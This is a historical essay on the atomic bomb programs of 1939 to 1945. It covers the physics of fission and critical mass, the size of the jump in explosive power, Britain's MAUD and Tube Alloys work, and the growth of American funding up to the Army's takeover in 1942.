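# The wartime atomic bomb programs of 1939 to 1945: who competed, what they spent, and whether spending explains the jump in explosive power

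## What a bomb required, and what it means to call it a jump

An atomic bomb is a weapon that gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and the news was in print within weeks. Over the next few years, five powers explored using this to make a weapon: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. By August 1945 only the United States had bombs. It built them through the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942 to 1946 with British and Canadian help. It tested a bomb in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, then dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6 and another on Nagasaki on August 9. The Soviet Union was the next to test a bomb, four years later.

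All five started from the same published physics, so the contrast needs explaining. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a short history for the US Department of Energy, gives a reason for most of them. Britain could not pay for a full program while it was fighting for survival. The German government never settled on a coherent strategy, Japan ran short of materials, and the Americans had an ocean on either side. (France, whose physicists did important early work, dropped out when Germany occupied it in June 1940.) These reasons are plausible, but how much they mattered depends on what a bomb required, and a few facts about uranium determine most of that.

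### Fission and the chain reaction

Every atom has a nucleus made of protons and neutrons at its center. The Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, fired neutrons at uranium, the heaviest element then known, and in what was left they found barium, which is not much more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the barium came from uranium nuclei that had broken in two, a process they called fission. The pieces of each nucleus together weighed slightly less than the original, and the missing mass had turned into energy.

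Physicists measure energy at the atomic scale in electron volts. One fission releases about 200 million of them, whereas burning paper releases only a few per molecule (Nagamiya 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). TNT, a better comparison for weapons, releases about 10 per molecule when it explodes. A TNT molecule weighs nearly the same as a uranium nucleus, so fission should release around 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein 2013) gives a similar result, 17 kilotons (the energy of 17,000 tons of TNT) from one kilogram of uranium that fissions completely.

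A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 million billion billion nuclei, and a bomb has to split a fair number of them almost at once. It does this through a chain reaction. Each fission releases between two and three neutrons on average, and if two of them split other nuclei, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight. After about 80 doublings, the count reaches every nucleus in the kilogram. Half the energy comes from the last doubling, so a chain that stops ten doublings early releases about a thousandth of what it could have. Meanwhile, the uranium is heating up and blowing itself apart, so a bomb has to use neutrons at the speed they have when they leave the nucleus. Slower neutrons split uranium more readily, but they take too long, and as Gosling notes, the metal would burst before it did much damage.

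### Critical mass

Not every neutron splits a nucleus. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter from the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account of the project for the American government, reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, lists the alternatives. A neutron can escape, be absorbed by an impurity, or be absorbed by the uranium without splitting it. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump, which grows with the square of its radius, but fission happens throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. Doubling the radius therefore roughly halves the number of escapes relative to fissions. The critical mass is the amount of material above which the chain reaction grows and below which it dies out.

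A small quantity of uranium therefore could not make a small bomb. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) was the secret paper in which Otto Frisch and a fellow refugee in Birmingham explained the idea to the British government. It states that more than the critical amount is explosive and anything less is "absolutely safe". A chemist can test a gram of a new explosive before trying a kilogram, but nobody could do that with uranium, because a tenth of a critical mass does not explode at all. A country that had collected half of what it needed had nothing of military use.

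At the start, no one knew how much fissile material a bomb needed. In the summer of 1940, by Smyth's account, people commonly guessed between 1 and 100 kilograms, so a government deciding whether to build plants faced a hundredfold uncertainty in how much they would have to produce. Frisch and Peierls estimated about a pound. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that their reasoning was sound but their estimate was far too low. Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, carried 64 kilograms of uranium.

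### Why the material needed an industry

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. Only uranium-235 can sustain the explosive chain reaction. Uranium-238 mostly hinders it by slowing fast neutrons and absorbing many of them. A uranium bomb therefore requires enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. By the spring of 1945 the American plants had raised it to between 80 and 89 percent, according to Nagamiya.

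Chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes because they behave identically in reactions, but they differ in mass by little more than 1 percent. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) explains that every enrichment method ultimately relies on that difference, and that each step gains so little that the process needs a great many steps. In 1940 nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale, except those of hydrogen. According to Gosling, a single laboratory spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. At that rate, the uranium in Little Boy would have taken more than a billion machine-years. Other methods looked better, but Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the wartime bomb laboratory, judges that almost all of them worked and none worked very well, and that a business that had to make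 a profit would have given up. The solution was to build huge numbers of separating units and run them around the clock, which took buildings, electricity and tens of thousands of workers.

The plutonium route avoids enrichment. It starts with a pile, the wartime word for a nuclear reactor. Natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction if a light material, called a moderator, slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 and less likely to be absorbed by uranium-238. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, a very scarce form of water made with the heavy isotope of hydrogen. A pile is far too big and slow to be a bomb, but some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into a short-lived element called neptunium, then into plutonium-239. American chemists identified plutonium in early 1941 and soon found that it fissions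 even more readily than uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two.

That was easier in some ways, but it still took an industry. A pile yields about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, by Popp and colleagues' figures. A one-megawatt pile would have needed more than 22 years to make the 6.2 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man. The program needed piles hundreds of times more powerful, which required tons of uranium and graphite with many impurities held to a few parts per million. Smyth recorded that up to 1940 the United States had made no more than a few grams of uranium metal. The used fuel was so radioactive that workers had to process it by remote control behind thick concrete.

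A uranium bomb could fire one piece of uranium into another. In 1944 scientists discovered that this was too slow for plutonium from a pile, which contains an isotope that sets off the chain reaction early. They had to turn to implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and nobody was sure it would work. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes both routes as expensive and unproven, which is why the Americans took both.

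### Ideas, decisions and labor

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher interested in what the bomb can teach about later technologies, arranged these requirements in a diagram in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He linked some steps with an "and", because a bomb needed the basic concepts, a major political commitment and a development program. He linked others with an "or", because a program could use uranium or plutonium, and a pile could use graphite or heavy water. He also rated the difficulty of each step. Almost every major power could manage an "easy" step in less than a year. An "extreme" step took the world's scientists many years, or took the largest industrial project anyone had ever attempted.

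Ord also separates "insight", the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy. If political decisions get a category of their own, the main steps sort roughly like this:

| Step | What it mainly needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fission | An idea | Physicists had caused it since 1934 without realizing; the explanation came in the winter of 1938–39 |
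| Chain reaction | An idea | Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of it in 1933; once fission was public, three others did within about a week |
| Uranium bomb with fast neutrons | An idea | British and Soviet physicists worked it out; the American program missed it for about two years |
| Layout for a natural-uranium pile | An idea | Szilard and Enrico Fermi found one in July 1939; Soviet physicists missed it until 1943 |
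| Plutonium as bomb material | An idea | American, German and British physicists saw it on paper in 1940 and 1941 |
| Major commitment | A political decision | Several governments made moderate ones; only the American one was major, from 1942 |
| Enrichment | Mass labor | Only the United States did it on the scale of a bomb |
| Making plutonium | Mass labor, after new chemistry | Only the United States did it on the scale of a bomb |
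| Implosion | Ideas from a few experts | Only the United States got that far |

Most of the ideas turned up in more than one country, but the commitment and the industry turned up in only one. Ord calls the five programs something of a natural experiment, and comparing them that way suggests that commitment was what the others lacked.

Ord based his ratings partly on how many programs failed at each step, but a program without much money never got to try enrichment seriously. The record therefore shows that nobody else did it during the war, but not that nobody else could have. Money is also a poor measure of insight. Ord puts all the scientific work at only 8 percent of American spending, yet he doubts that any country could have found many more elite scientists in the time available.

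The categories also overlap. In 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said a bomb would be impossible without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The labor such a factory would need depended on a question of physics, namely how much uranium-235 a bomb requires. When Frisch and Peierls argued, after a few days of calculation, that the amount was very small, the estimated size of the factory fell and a government could take the proposal seriously.

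### Measuring the jump

The jump in explosive power is the rise in energy released per kilogram of explosive, with TNT counting as 1. Weight matters because an aircraft has to carry the weapon. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden advances in the history of technology, traced explosives from gunpowder onward in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. It found none before the atomic bomb that beat hexanitrobenzene, which is not quite twice as effective as TNT. Explosives had therefore improved roughly threefold in more than a thousand years. The atomic figures below are calculated from Wellerstein's weights and yields.

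| Explosive | Mass counted | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder | Explosive only | about 0.55 |
| Hexanitrobenzene | Explosive only | about 1.8 |
| Little Boy | Whole bomb, 4,400 kg | about 3,400 |
| Fat Man | Whole bomb, 4,700 kg | about 4,300 |
| Little Boy | Uranium only, 64 kg | about 230,000 |
| Fat Man | Plutonium only, 6.2 kg | about 3.2 million |
| Uranium-235, complete fission | Uranium only | about 17 million |

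The size of the jump depends on how much of the bomb is weighed. The whole-bomb figures are cautious, and even slightly understate the atomic bomb's advantage, because conventional bombs have heavy casings too. Britain's Grand Slam, a ten-ton bomb of the same war, had the explosive power of only about two thirds of its own weight in TNT. AI Impacts used whole-bomb weight and still found a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The group had only thin evidence on cost, and found no clear sign that the first atomic bombs delivered more explosive power per dollar.

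Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the lack of explosives of intermediate power to the sources of energy. Nuclear sources typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and the best chemical source and the worst nuclear one are three orders of magnitude apart, with nothing between them. Critical mass is another obvious possible explanation, since it rules out tiny bombs. A contributor to the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* cites both energy density and critical mass, arguing that the way chain reactions work makes a weak nuclear weapon hard to build. AI Impacts, in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, disagrees about critical mass. It points out that older explosives also relied on chain reactions, and attributes the jump to the new kind of energy.

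The energy gap between fission and chemical explosives probably explains the jump better than critical mass does. Little Boy was crude, and only about 1.3 percent of its uranium fissioned, yet it released thousands of times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. Fissioning a quarter of a gram would have been enough to equal the bomb's weight of 4,400 kilograms in TNT. Critical mass explains why nobody could start with a small bomb, but even a very inefficient bomb would have been far more powerful than a conventional one of the same weight.

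None of this determines who would build the bomb or when, which are separate questions from how big the step was and need different evidence. Explaining why it was the United States means comparing what each program's scientists knew, what its government decided and what materials it could get. Explaining the date means finding out how long the plants took and whether an earlier or larger commitment would have brought it forward. For the size of the step, the question is whether a slower or poorer program would have built a weaker bomb, or much the same bomb some years later.

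## Britain, 1940 to 1943: the first sound calculation and the judgment that it could not build alone

Britain was the first of the five powers to work out how a uranium bomb could function, and the first whose leader approved a program to make one. In August 1943, two years after that approval, it gave up on building its own bomb during the war and joined the American project. It did so because the government had learned how much the factory would require, not because its scientists had run into a problem with the physics.

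### A mass small enough to carry

At the start of 1940 the British government had little reason to spend money on uranium. Sir Henry Tizard, who advised it on air defense, had put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. George Thomson's team at Imperial College London had failed to start a chain reaction in natural uranium, and by February Thomson thought the work was not worth continuing. Estimates of the critical mass also implied a bomb too heavy for any aircraft to carry. Francis Perrin in Paris had arrived at about 40 tons, and Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, had also got an answer in tons in 1939.

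Peierls and Otto Frisch had time to look at the problem again because, as enemy aliens, they could not work on the university's secret radar project. In March 1940 they asked what would happen if uranium-235 were separated out and used in nearly pure form. Without the uranium-238, fast neutrons alone could sustain the chain reaction. They calculated how large a sphere had to be for fission to replace the neutrons that escaped, and got a critical radius of 2.1 centimeters, about that of a golf ball. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum rounded the sphere's mass to about a pound and estimated that the explosion would equal that of 1,000 tons of dynamite.

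Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass far too low and were also wrong about much of the practical side. They expected separation to take several months at best, in a plant that need not be big enough to attract attention, but the American plant that used the method Britain later chose was the largest building in the world in 1944. The separation method they favored did not work with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that a plant would have to use, as Frisch helped to discover in 1941. They admitted that they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate the cost, but thought it "certainly not prohibitive".

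Even so, the memorandum gave the government a proposal it could decide on. It described a bomb light enough for an aircraft to carry, a process to try for separating uranium-235, and a cheap first step, since separating even a small amount would settle the critical size. The work was also urgent, because all the data were in print and German scientists might already have had the same idea. No shelter would protect anyone, and Frisch and Peierls saw no effective reply to a German bomb except a British one, which would take months to make. They doubted that Britain should attack with the weapon, because radioactive material carried on the wind would kill civilians, but they concluded that it should start work at once even if it never meant to do so. A skeptic who thought the odds were poor could accept this, because some experiments would cost little compared with the risk that Germany would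 build the bomb first.

### What the MAUD Committee reported

The government set up a committee under Thomson that spring. It was soon called MAUD, after a puzzling name in a telegram from Niels Bohr that turned out to belong to his children's former governess. The committee paid for research at four universities and at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's big chemical company. Fakley (1983) writes in *The British Mission*, a short history drawn from Margaret Gowing's official account of the British program, that by the end of 1940 nothing had contradicted the original prediction that a bomb was possible. The committee reported at the end of July 1941.

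The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had ended up convinced. It estimated that a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. For comparison, it described the munitions ship that blew up at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 and destroyed almost everything within three quarters of a mile. ICI thought that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, barring major unforeseen difficulties. The plant would use gaseous diffusion. It would pump a uranium gas through very fine gauze over and over, because the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. A plant that made a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million.

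The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. But the government did not have to commit everything at once, since no really large spending would come until engineers had tested a 20-stage model. The committee recommended giving the work the highest priority and continuing to collaborate with the Americans. It paid little attention to plutonium, partly because it doubted that a plutonium bomb would work and partly because plutonium looked expensive to make.

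A handful of university laboratories predicted the jump in explosive power to within a factor of two, four years ahead and before anyone had built a plant. The committee's figures imply that a kilogram of uranium-235 in a bomb would equal about 160,000 kilograms of TNT, and Little Boy produced the equivalent of about 230,000 for each kilogram of its uranium. The laboratories were less accurate about how much uranium a bomb needed. By American estimates of late 1942, the 11 kilograms they specified was below the critical mass and would not have exploded.

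The cost estimate was much less accurate. At the wartime exchange rate of four dollars to the pound, £5 million was $20 million. In December 1942 the committee running the American project, which included the research chief Vannevar Bush, priced a diffusion plant with the same output, a kilogram a day, at $150 million without the uranium supply (Bush and the Military Policy Committee, 1942, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*). It also said that an efficient bomb would need 25 kilograms, so the plant would supply little more than one bomb a month. The capacity to make one bomb a month would cost about $7 million on the MAUD figures and $125 million on the American ones. The plant that the Americans eventually built cost about $500 million to construct and run through 1945.

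The committee had done about as much as it could in a laboratory. Its worst mistake was to judge that the remaining work did "not appear unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". It also claimed that uranium would be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same damage, but this depended entirely on the £5 million cost estimate.

The low price probably mattered more to Britain's decision to start than the small size of the bomb, because £5 million made the bomb look like something Britain could build by itself in the middle of a war. Frisch and Peierls had estimated that a bomb would need one pound of uranium. The MAUD report raised that estimate to 25 pounds and still recommended building the bomb.

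### How Britain lost its lead

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, took the matter to the prime minister, who approved the project on August 30, 1941, without waiting for the official advice. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) quotes Churchill's note, in which he wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. A scientific panel then met seven times in September and recommended a pilot plant in Britain and a full-scale plant in Canada.

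Churchill never raised the bomb with his Cabinet. According to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, a collection of documents on British nuclear decisions, he refused in March 1944 even to tell the ministers for the army, navy and air force about it. The ministers whose departments would have had to give up steel and labor therefore had no chance to argue about it.

The program got a cover name, Tube Alloys, and an office in the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. Sir John Anderson was the minister in charge, and Wallace Akers, ICI's research director, ran it. The program was still small in 1942, when Britain was spending about £430,000 a year on research, plus £150,000 for four prototype diffusion units, which a team of about 70 later tested in Wales. The Americans were spending £8.75 million a year on research, about 20 times as much, and had signed construction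 contracts worth £100 million.

A year earlier the British project had been ahead of the American one. President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill on October 11, 1941, proposing that they correspond or talk about the bomb. Churchill agreed only in December, according to Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes his response as unenthusiastic, because the British wanted to keep their more advanced project separate and regarded the United States, still neutral, as a security risk. Soviet spies had already infiltrated the British project. Meanwhile the MAUD report, which Bush had seen in draft in July, was helping to persuade Washington to commit itself.

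Akers led a mission to the United States in 1942 and was impressed by how much the Americans had organized. Michael Perrin, another Tube Alloys official, also visited and warned that the Americans would soon be so far ahead that they would see "no reason for our butting in". In June Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share everything, but they did not put the agreement in writing.

On July 30 Anderson told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little or nothing to offer in a merger. Churchill accepted his advice, which meant building the production plant in America, but the decision came too late to secure good terms. When Anderson sent written proposals in August, the US Army was taking over the American project, and the Americans put off the question.

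The Americans then restricted what they told the British. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter of December 14 in which James Conant, Bush's colleague and the president of Harvard, explained why. Conant wrote that allies should share secrets only to help win the current war, and that telling Britain how to produce fissile material would not help because Britain was not producing any. He recognized that Canada might withhold heavy water and uranium in return, but thought the Americans could manage. Roosevelt approved the restrictions that month, and the British retaliated by no longer sending information and scientists.

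In a telegram of February 16, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, Churchill (1943) complained that the Americans were asking for British results while refusing to share any of their own. Kimball cites the historian Robin Edmonds, who thought that the Americans suspected the British of trying to profit cheaply from an American enterprise, while the British suspected the Americans of trying to set up a monopoly.

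### What a British bomb would have taken

With the exchange broken off, the British worked out what it would take to make a bomb by either route without American help.

| Requirement | British estimate, winter of 1942–43 |
|---|---|
| Research for a diffusion plant | up to £3 million |
| Building the plant, for 1 kg of enriched uranium a day | up to £50 million |
| A pile in Canada, for 1 kg of plutonium a day | £5 million and up to five years |
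| Heavy water for the pile | £5 million to £10 million |
| Uranium metal | £1.5 million |
| Workers | 20,000, many of them highly skilled |
| Steel | 500,000 tons |
| Electricity | 500,000 kilowatts |

The diffusion plant alone could now cost ten times the MAUD figure for the same output. Still, money was not the real obstacle. The whole list comes to about £70 million, or $280 million, when Canada was giving Britain a billion dollars toward the war. The steel was also within reach, at roughly 4 percent of Britain's annual production.

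Labor was harder to find. The MAUD Committee had warned in 1941 that the plant would need workers as skilled as those who made turbines, and that the committee was already struggling to recruit scientists. Such people were busy on other war work. The estimate of 20,000 workers was also probably too low. The Americans had more than 25,000 on site at the peak of building their diffusion plant, which was only one of their ways of producing material for a bomb.

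Bombing was a real danger, but people may later have given it too much weight as a reason for moving the project to America. Sir Edward Appleton, whose department housed Tube Alloys, told the King's private secretary in 1945 that the project had moved because it was too vulnerable during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941. The British Academy points out that the decision came after the Blitz. Building in Canada would also have avoided the bombers, and the scientific panel had suggested that from the start. Bruce (1944), *Bruce to Prime Minister's Department*, records that when Anderson explained the move to Australia's representative in London, he said only that America was more suitable for the experimental work than "these Islands".

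Time seems to have been the main reason Britain judged that it could not build a bomb alone. The project would have needed overwhelming priority and disrupted other war work, and even then a bomb was unlikely to be ready before the war in Europe ended. Fakley calls this conclusion self-evident in hindsight. The Americans faced a similar choice, though they had far more resources. Bush and the Military Policy Committee warned that without the highest priority for materials and staff, delays might make their own project not worth continuing as a wartime weapon.

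So Britain could have built a plant, but doing so would have taken too much from other war work for a weapon that would probably arrive too late. Events after the war support this reading. A poorer Britain decided in January 1947 to make a bomb, found £100 million for it without telling Parliament, and tested one in October 1952. A wartime program that took as long from Churchill's approval in August 1941 would have tested its bomb in the spring of 1947. The comparison is rough, because the postwar team had learned a great deal in America, while a wartime team would have been in more of a hurry. The London Review of Books' *Churchill's Bomb*, a review of a book by Graham Farmelo, opens with an invented history in which Churchill bombs Berlin in July 1947, after a landing in France has failed partly because the bomb used up so much money and equipment. The planners of 1943 were worried about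 the same diversion of resources.

### The Quebec Agreement

The officials who saw the estimates all agreed that Britain should approach the Americans once more before starting on its own. Churchill also found the estimates useful for bargaining. Kimball writes that he arrived in Washington in May 1943 with studies of an independent British bomb, intending to put pressure on Roosevelt. Cherwell told the Americans that Britain wanted the weapon mainly to restrain the Soviet Union after the war, but this did not ease their suspicions. On July 20 Roosevelt nevertheless ordered full exchange to resume, and in London that month Churchill gave up any interest in commercial uses.

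In the *Quebec Agreement*, signed on August 19, Roosevelt and Churchill (1943) promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. The president would decide Britain's share of any postwar commercial benefits. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists in the same field could exchange everything, but information about large plants would depend on case-by-case arrangements. That last clause gave the Americans wide discretion. Wellerstein notes that they kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, the American plutonium production site.

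The agreement also stated that duplicating the plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be "an improvident use of war resources".

When the exchange resumed, General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, gave the British a progress report, and the scale of the American effort staggered them. The estimated total cost was already more than a billion dollars, by Fakley's account, while Britain spent about half a million pounds in 1943. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and Britain's senior scientist on the project, concluded that his country should help the Americans and give up on a wartime project in England. About 35 British scientists went to Berkeley to work on enrichment, and 19 went to Los Alamos. Groves later acknowledged their contribution but said the United States could have managed without them.

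Britain left the race partly because the United States, its ally, was already building the plants. A second set would mainly have strengthened Britain's position after the war, while drawing resources away from the fighting. The American investment therefore helped keep the number of competitors small, which makes it hard to treat investment and the number of competitors as separate causes of what happened in 1945.

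## The United States, 1939 to 1942: from a small committee to full commitment

The United States was at peace and had more money and more physicists than Britain, but it did much less while British physicists were working out how a bomb could function. By November 1941 the American government had approved a total of about $300,000 for uranium research. In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved $500 million to build plants. Nobody had yet enriched uranium or made plutonium in quantity, so the scientists' results explain only part of the increase.

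### A committee with $6,000

Physicists first approached the government in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy and arranged for Enrico Fermi to explain fission. The Navy asked the physicists to keep in touch. That summer Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, both Hungarian refugees, turned to President Roosevelt instead. They got Albert Einstein to sign a letter in which he warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" and said he believed Germany was supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to the White House on October 11. Roosevelt worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning.

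Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium, usually called the Uranium Committee. Its chairman was Lyman Briggs, head of the government's measurement laboratory, and its other members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. On November 1 it recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for pile research. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 the following February. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that about $3,200 of this went on graphite and cadmium.

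By its meeting on April 28, 1940, the committee had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. Most of those present seem to have wanted faster work, but they made no definite recommendation because Columbia would soon have new measurements on graphite.

In June, as France was falling, Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt in less than ten minutes to create the National Defense Research Committee, which would organize science for the war. It took over the Uranium Committee and kept Briggs as chairman. Bush removed the military members and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This excluded Szilard, Wigner and Fermi, who had done much of the work to interest the government, although the committee still consulted some of the refugees. The first contract under the new arrangement, $40,000 for Columbia, took effect in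 November 1940, a year after the Uranium Committee's first report. In November 1941, there were 16 projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, notes that almost no public money went to physics before the war, so the refugees were asking for something with little precedent. Scientists' opinions of the idea also ranged from impossible to certain. The Nuclear Museum's *Early Government Support* (2014) finds no real urgency among Briggs's committee or other officials in late 1939. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush and his colleagues feared that the research would produce only a source of power, which would not help much in the war.

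### Slow neutrons and the report of May 1941

Bush's worry made sense because the bomb many physicists imagined did not seem like a powerful weapon. Popp and colleagues write that the prevailing idea in late 1939 was an explosion driven by slow neutrons. Niels Bohr, the leading advocate of this view, also thought that such an explosion would shut itself down at a few thousand degrees.

Historians disagree about how long the Americans held this belief. Gosling writes that by the spring of 1940 physicists knew a bomb would need fast neutrons but lacked the enriched samples to test whether uranium-235 could sustain a fast chain reaction. Ord writes that the American program did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained the idea. The government's review in May 1941 fits Ord's account better.

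Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory led the country in building particle accelerators, prompted that review. His colleagues had just identified plutonium, and by May Glenn Seaborg had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. If a pile could make plutonium, the pile experiments had a military use. Lawrence thought Briggs was far too slow, and Karl Compton, a physicist working on radar, passed his complaints on to Bush with a warning that the British were ahead. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the whole subject. Karl's brother Arthur Compton, of the University of Chicago, led the review.

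Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, urged a much stronger effort over the next six months. He described a chain reaction that depended on slowing the neutrons down, and listed three uses for it:

- radioactive material for aircraft to scatter over enemy territory, not before 1943
- power for submarines and other ships, about three years after the first chain reaction
- bombs, hardly before 1945

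The bombs would need concentrated uranium-235 or another element that fissions when it captures slow neutrons. Compton did not discuss a fast-neutron bomb. He wanted work on enrichment to continue, but without the "urgent emphasis" he gave to piles running on ordinary uranium. He expected a usable chain reaction to cost about $2 million. He also reassured the government that most of the physicists involved were not qualified for important posts elsewhere in defense.

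Bush could not tell from the first review whether uranium could matter in a war that the United States might soon enter. A second review, on July 11, examined the engineering but gave no assurance of immediate use either. It included a memorandum in which Lawrence wrote that a fast-neutron reaction was likely with large amounts of plutonium, and called the result a "super bomb". The idea of a fast-neutron bomb had therefore reached Bush's advisers by July, but as the last of three possibilities in the memorandum.

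### The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit

A few days later Bush and James Conant received a draft of the MAUD report, which made the case for a fast-neutron uranium bomb. Bush was by then better placed to act on it, because he had become head of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development on June 28 and reported directly to Roosevelt. Conant had taken over the National Defense Research Committee.

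Briggs had the British findings too, but he filed them away. In August, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had not responded. He learned that Briggs had not shown his committee the report, according to *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence*, a history from Y-12, the Tennessee site where Lawrence's method later went into production. Oliphant took the results directly to Lawrence.

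Bush and Conant had seen a draft of the report in July, so Briggs had not kept it from the people at the top. Oliphant's visit mattered because he told Lawrence, an energetic working physicist, what the British had found. In September Lawrence and Arthur Compton talked to Conant at an anniversary celebration in Chicago. Conant replied that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got", according to the Nuclear Museum. Bush asked the Academy for a third review, this time with specific questions about critical mass and destructive power.

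### Roosevelt's decisions

Bush went to the White House on October 9, 1941, without waiting for the answers. He summarized the British findings for Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace and stressed the uncertainties. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush he could go as fast as possible on research and could ask the Army about construction, but needed the president's permission before starting production. Roosevelt said he could find the money. He also restricted discussion of policy to six people: himself, Wallace, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Conant.

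Compton delivered the third review on November 6. It estimated the critical mass at 2 to 100 kilograms and the cost of enrichment at $50 million to $100 million. With every possible effort, bombs might be available in three or four years. Bush forwarded the review to Roosevelt on November 27, and Roosevelt returned it on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten "OK" and a suggestion that Bush keep it in his own safe. By then Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, and Bush had reorganized the work under Lawrence, Compton and the Columbia chemist Harold Urey.

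On March 9 Bush (1942), in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, reported that the bomb looked more powerful than he had thought in October and seemed to need less material. He expected that production plants could be started by the summer, and proposed handing the whole matter to the War Department then. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, treats this reply as the authorization to move from studying whether weapons were possible to an Army project to build them. In June Roosevelt approved a plan that divided the work between Bush's office and the Army's engineers.

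The Army first chose Colonel James Marshall to run the project, but he knew no nuclear physics and put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. The project also struggled to get scarce materials because programs with higher priority ratings got them first. On September 17 the Army replaced Marshall as head of the project with Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had moved to buy the site and obtained a higher rating, which Ord identifies as AA-1.

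Ord dates the start of major commitment from that month. He calculates from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history that the program spent about $15 million in the three years before it and about $1.8 billion in the three years after, roughly 120 times as much. The sums below, some approved and some spent, show how the increase began.

| Date | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
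| February 1940 | $6,000 | First grant |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | Contract with Columbia |
| November 1941 | about $300,000 | All 16 projects approved so far |
| March 1942 | about $2.6 million | The 26 contracts on Bush's list |
| Mid-1942 | about $84 million | Proposed budget for 1943 |
| September 1942 | about $15 million | All spending since October 1939 |
| December 1942 | $500 million | Plants and other work that Roosevelt approved |
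| August 1945 | about $1.8 billion | Spending since September 1942 |

Nearly all of the first $15 million must have been spent in the ten months before Groves arrived. The three years of minor commitment consisted of two years with almost no spending and a third in which spending grew very fast. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project and that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. That seems right about the decisions, while Ord's date marks when spending reached an industrial scale.

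### What changed the government's mind

Fear of Germany cannot explain the timing by itself, because it was present from the start. According to the Department of Energy, it was Roosevelt's reason for approving uranium research in October 1939. The news from Berlin in April 1940 did not lead even to a recommendation. In his letter of March 1942, Bush admitted that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got and had taken no definite steps to find out.

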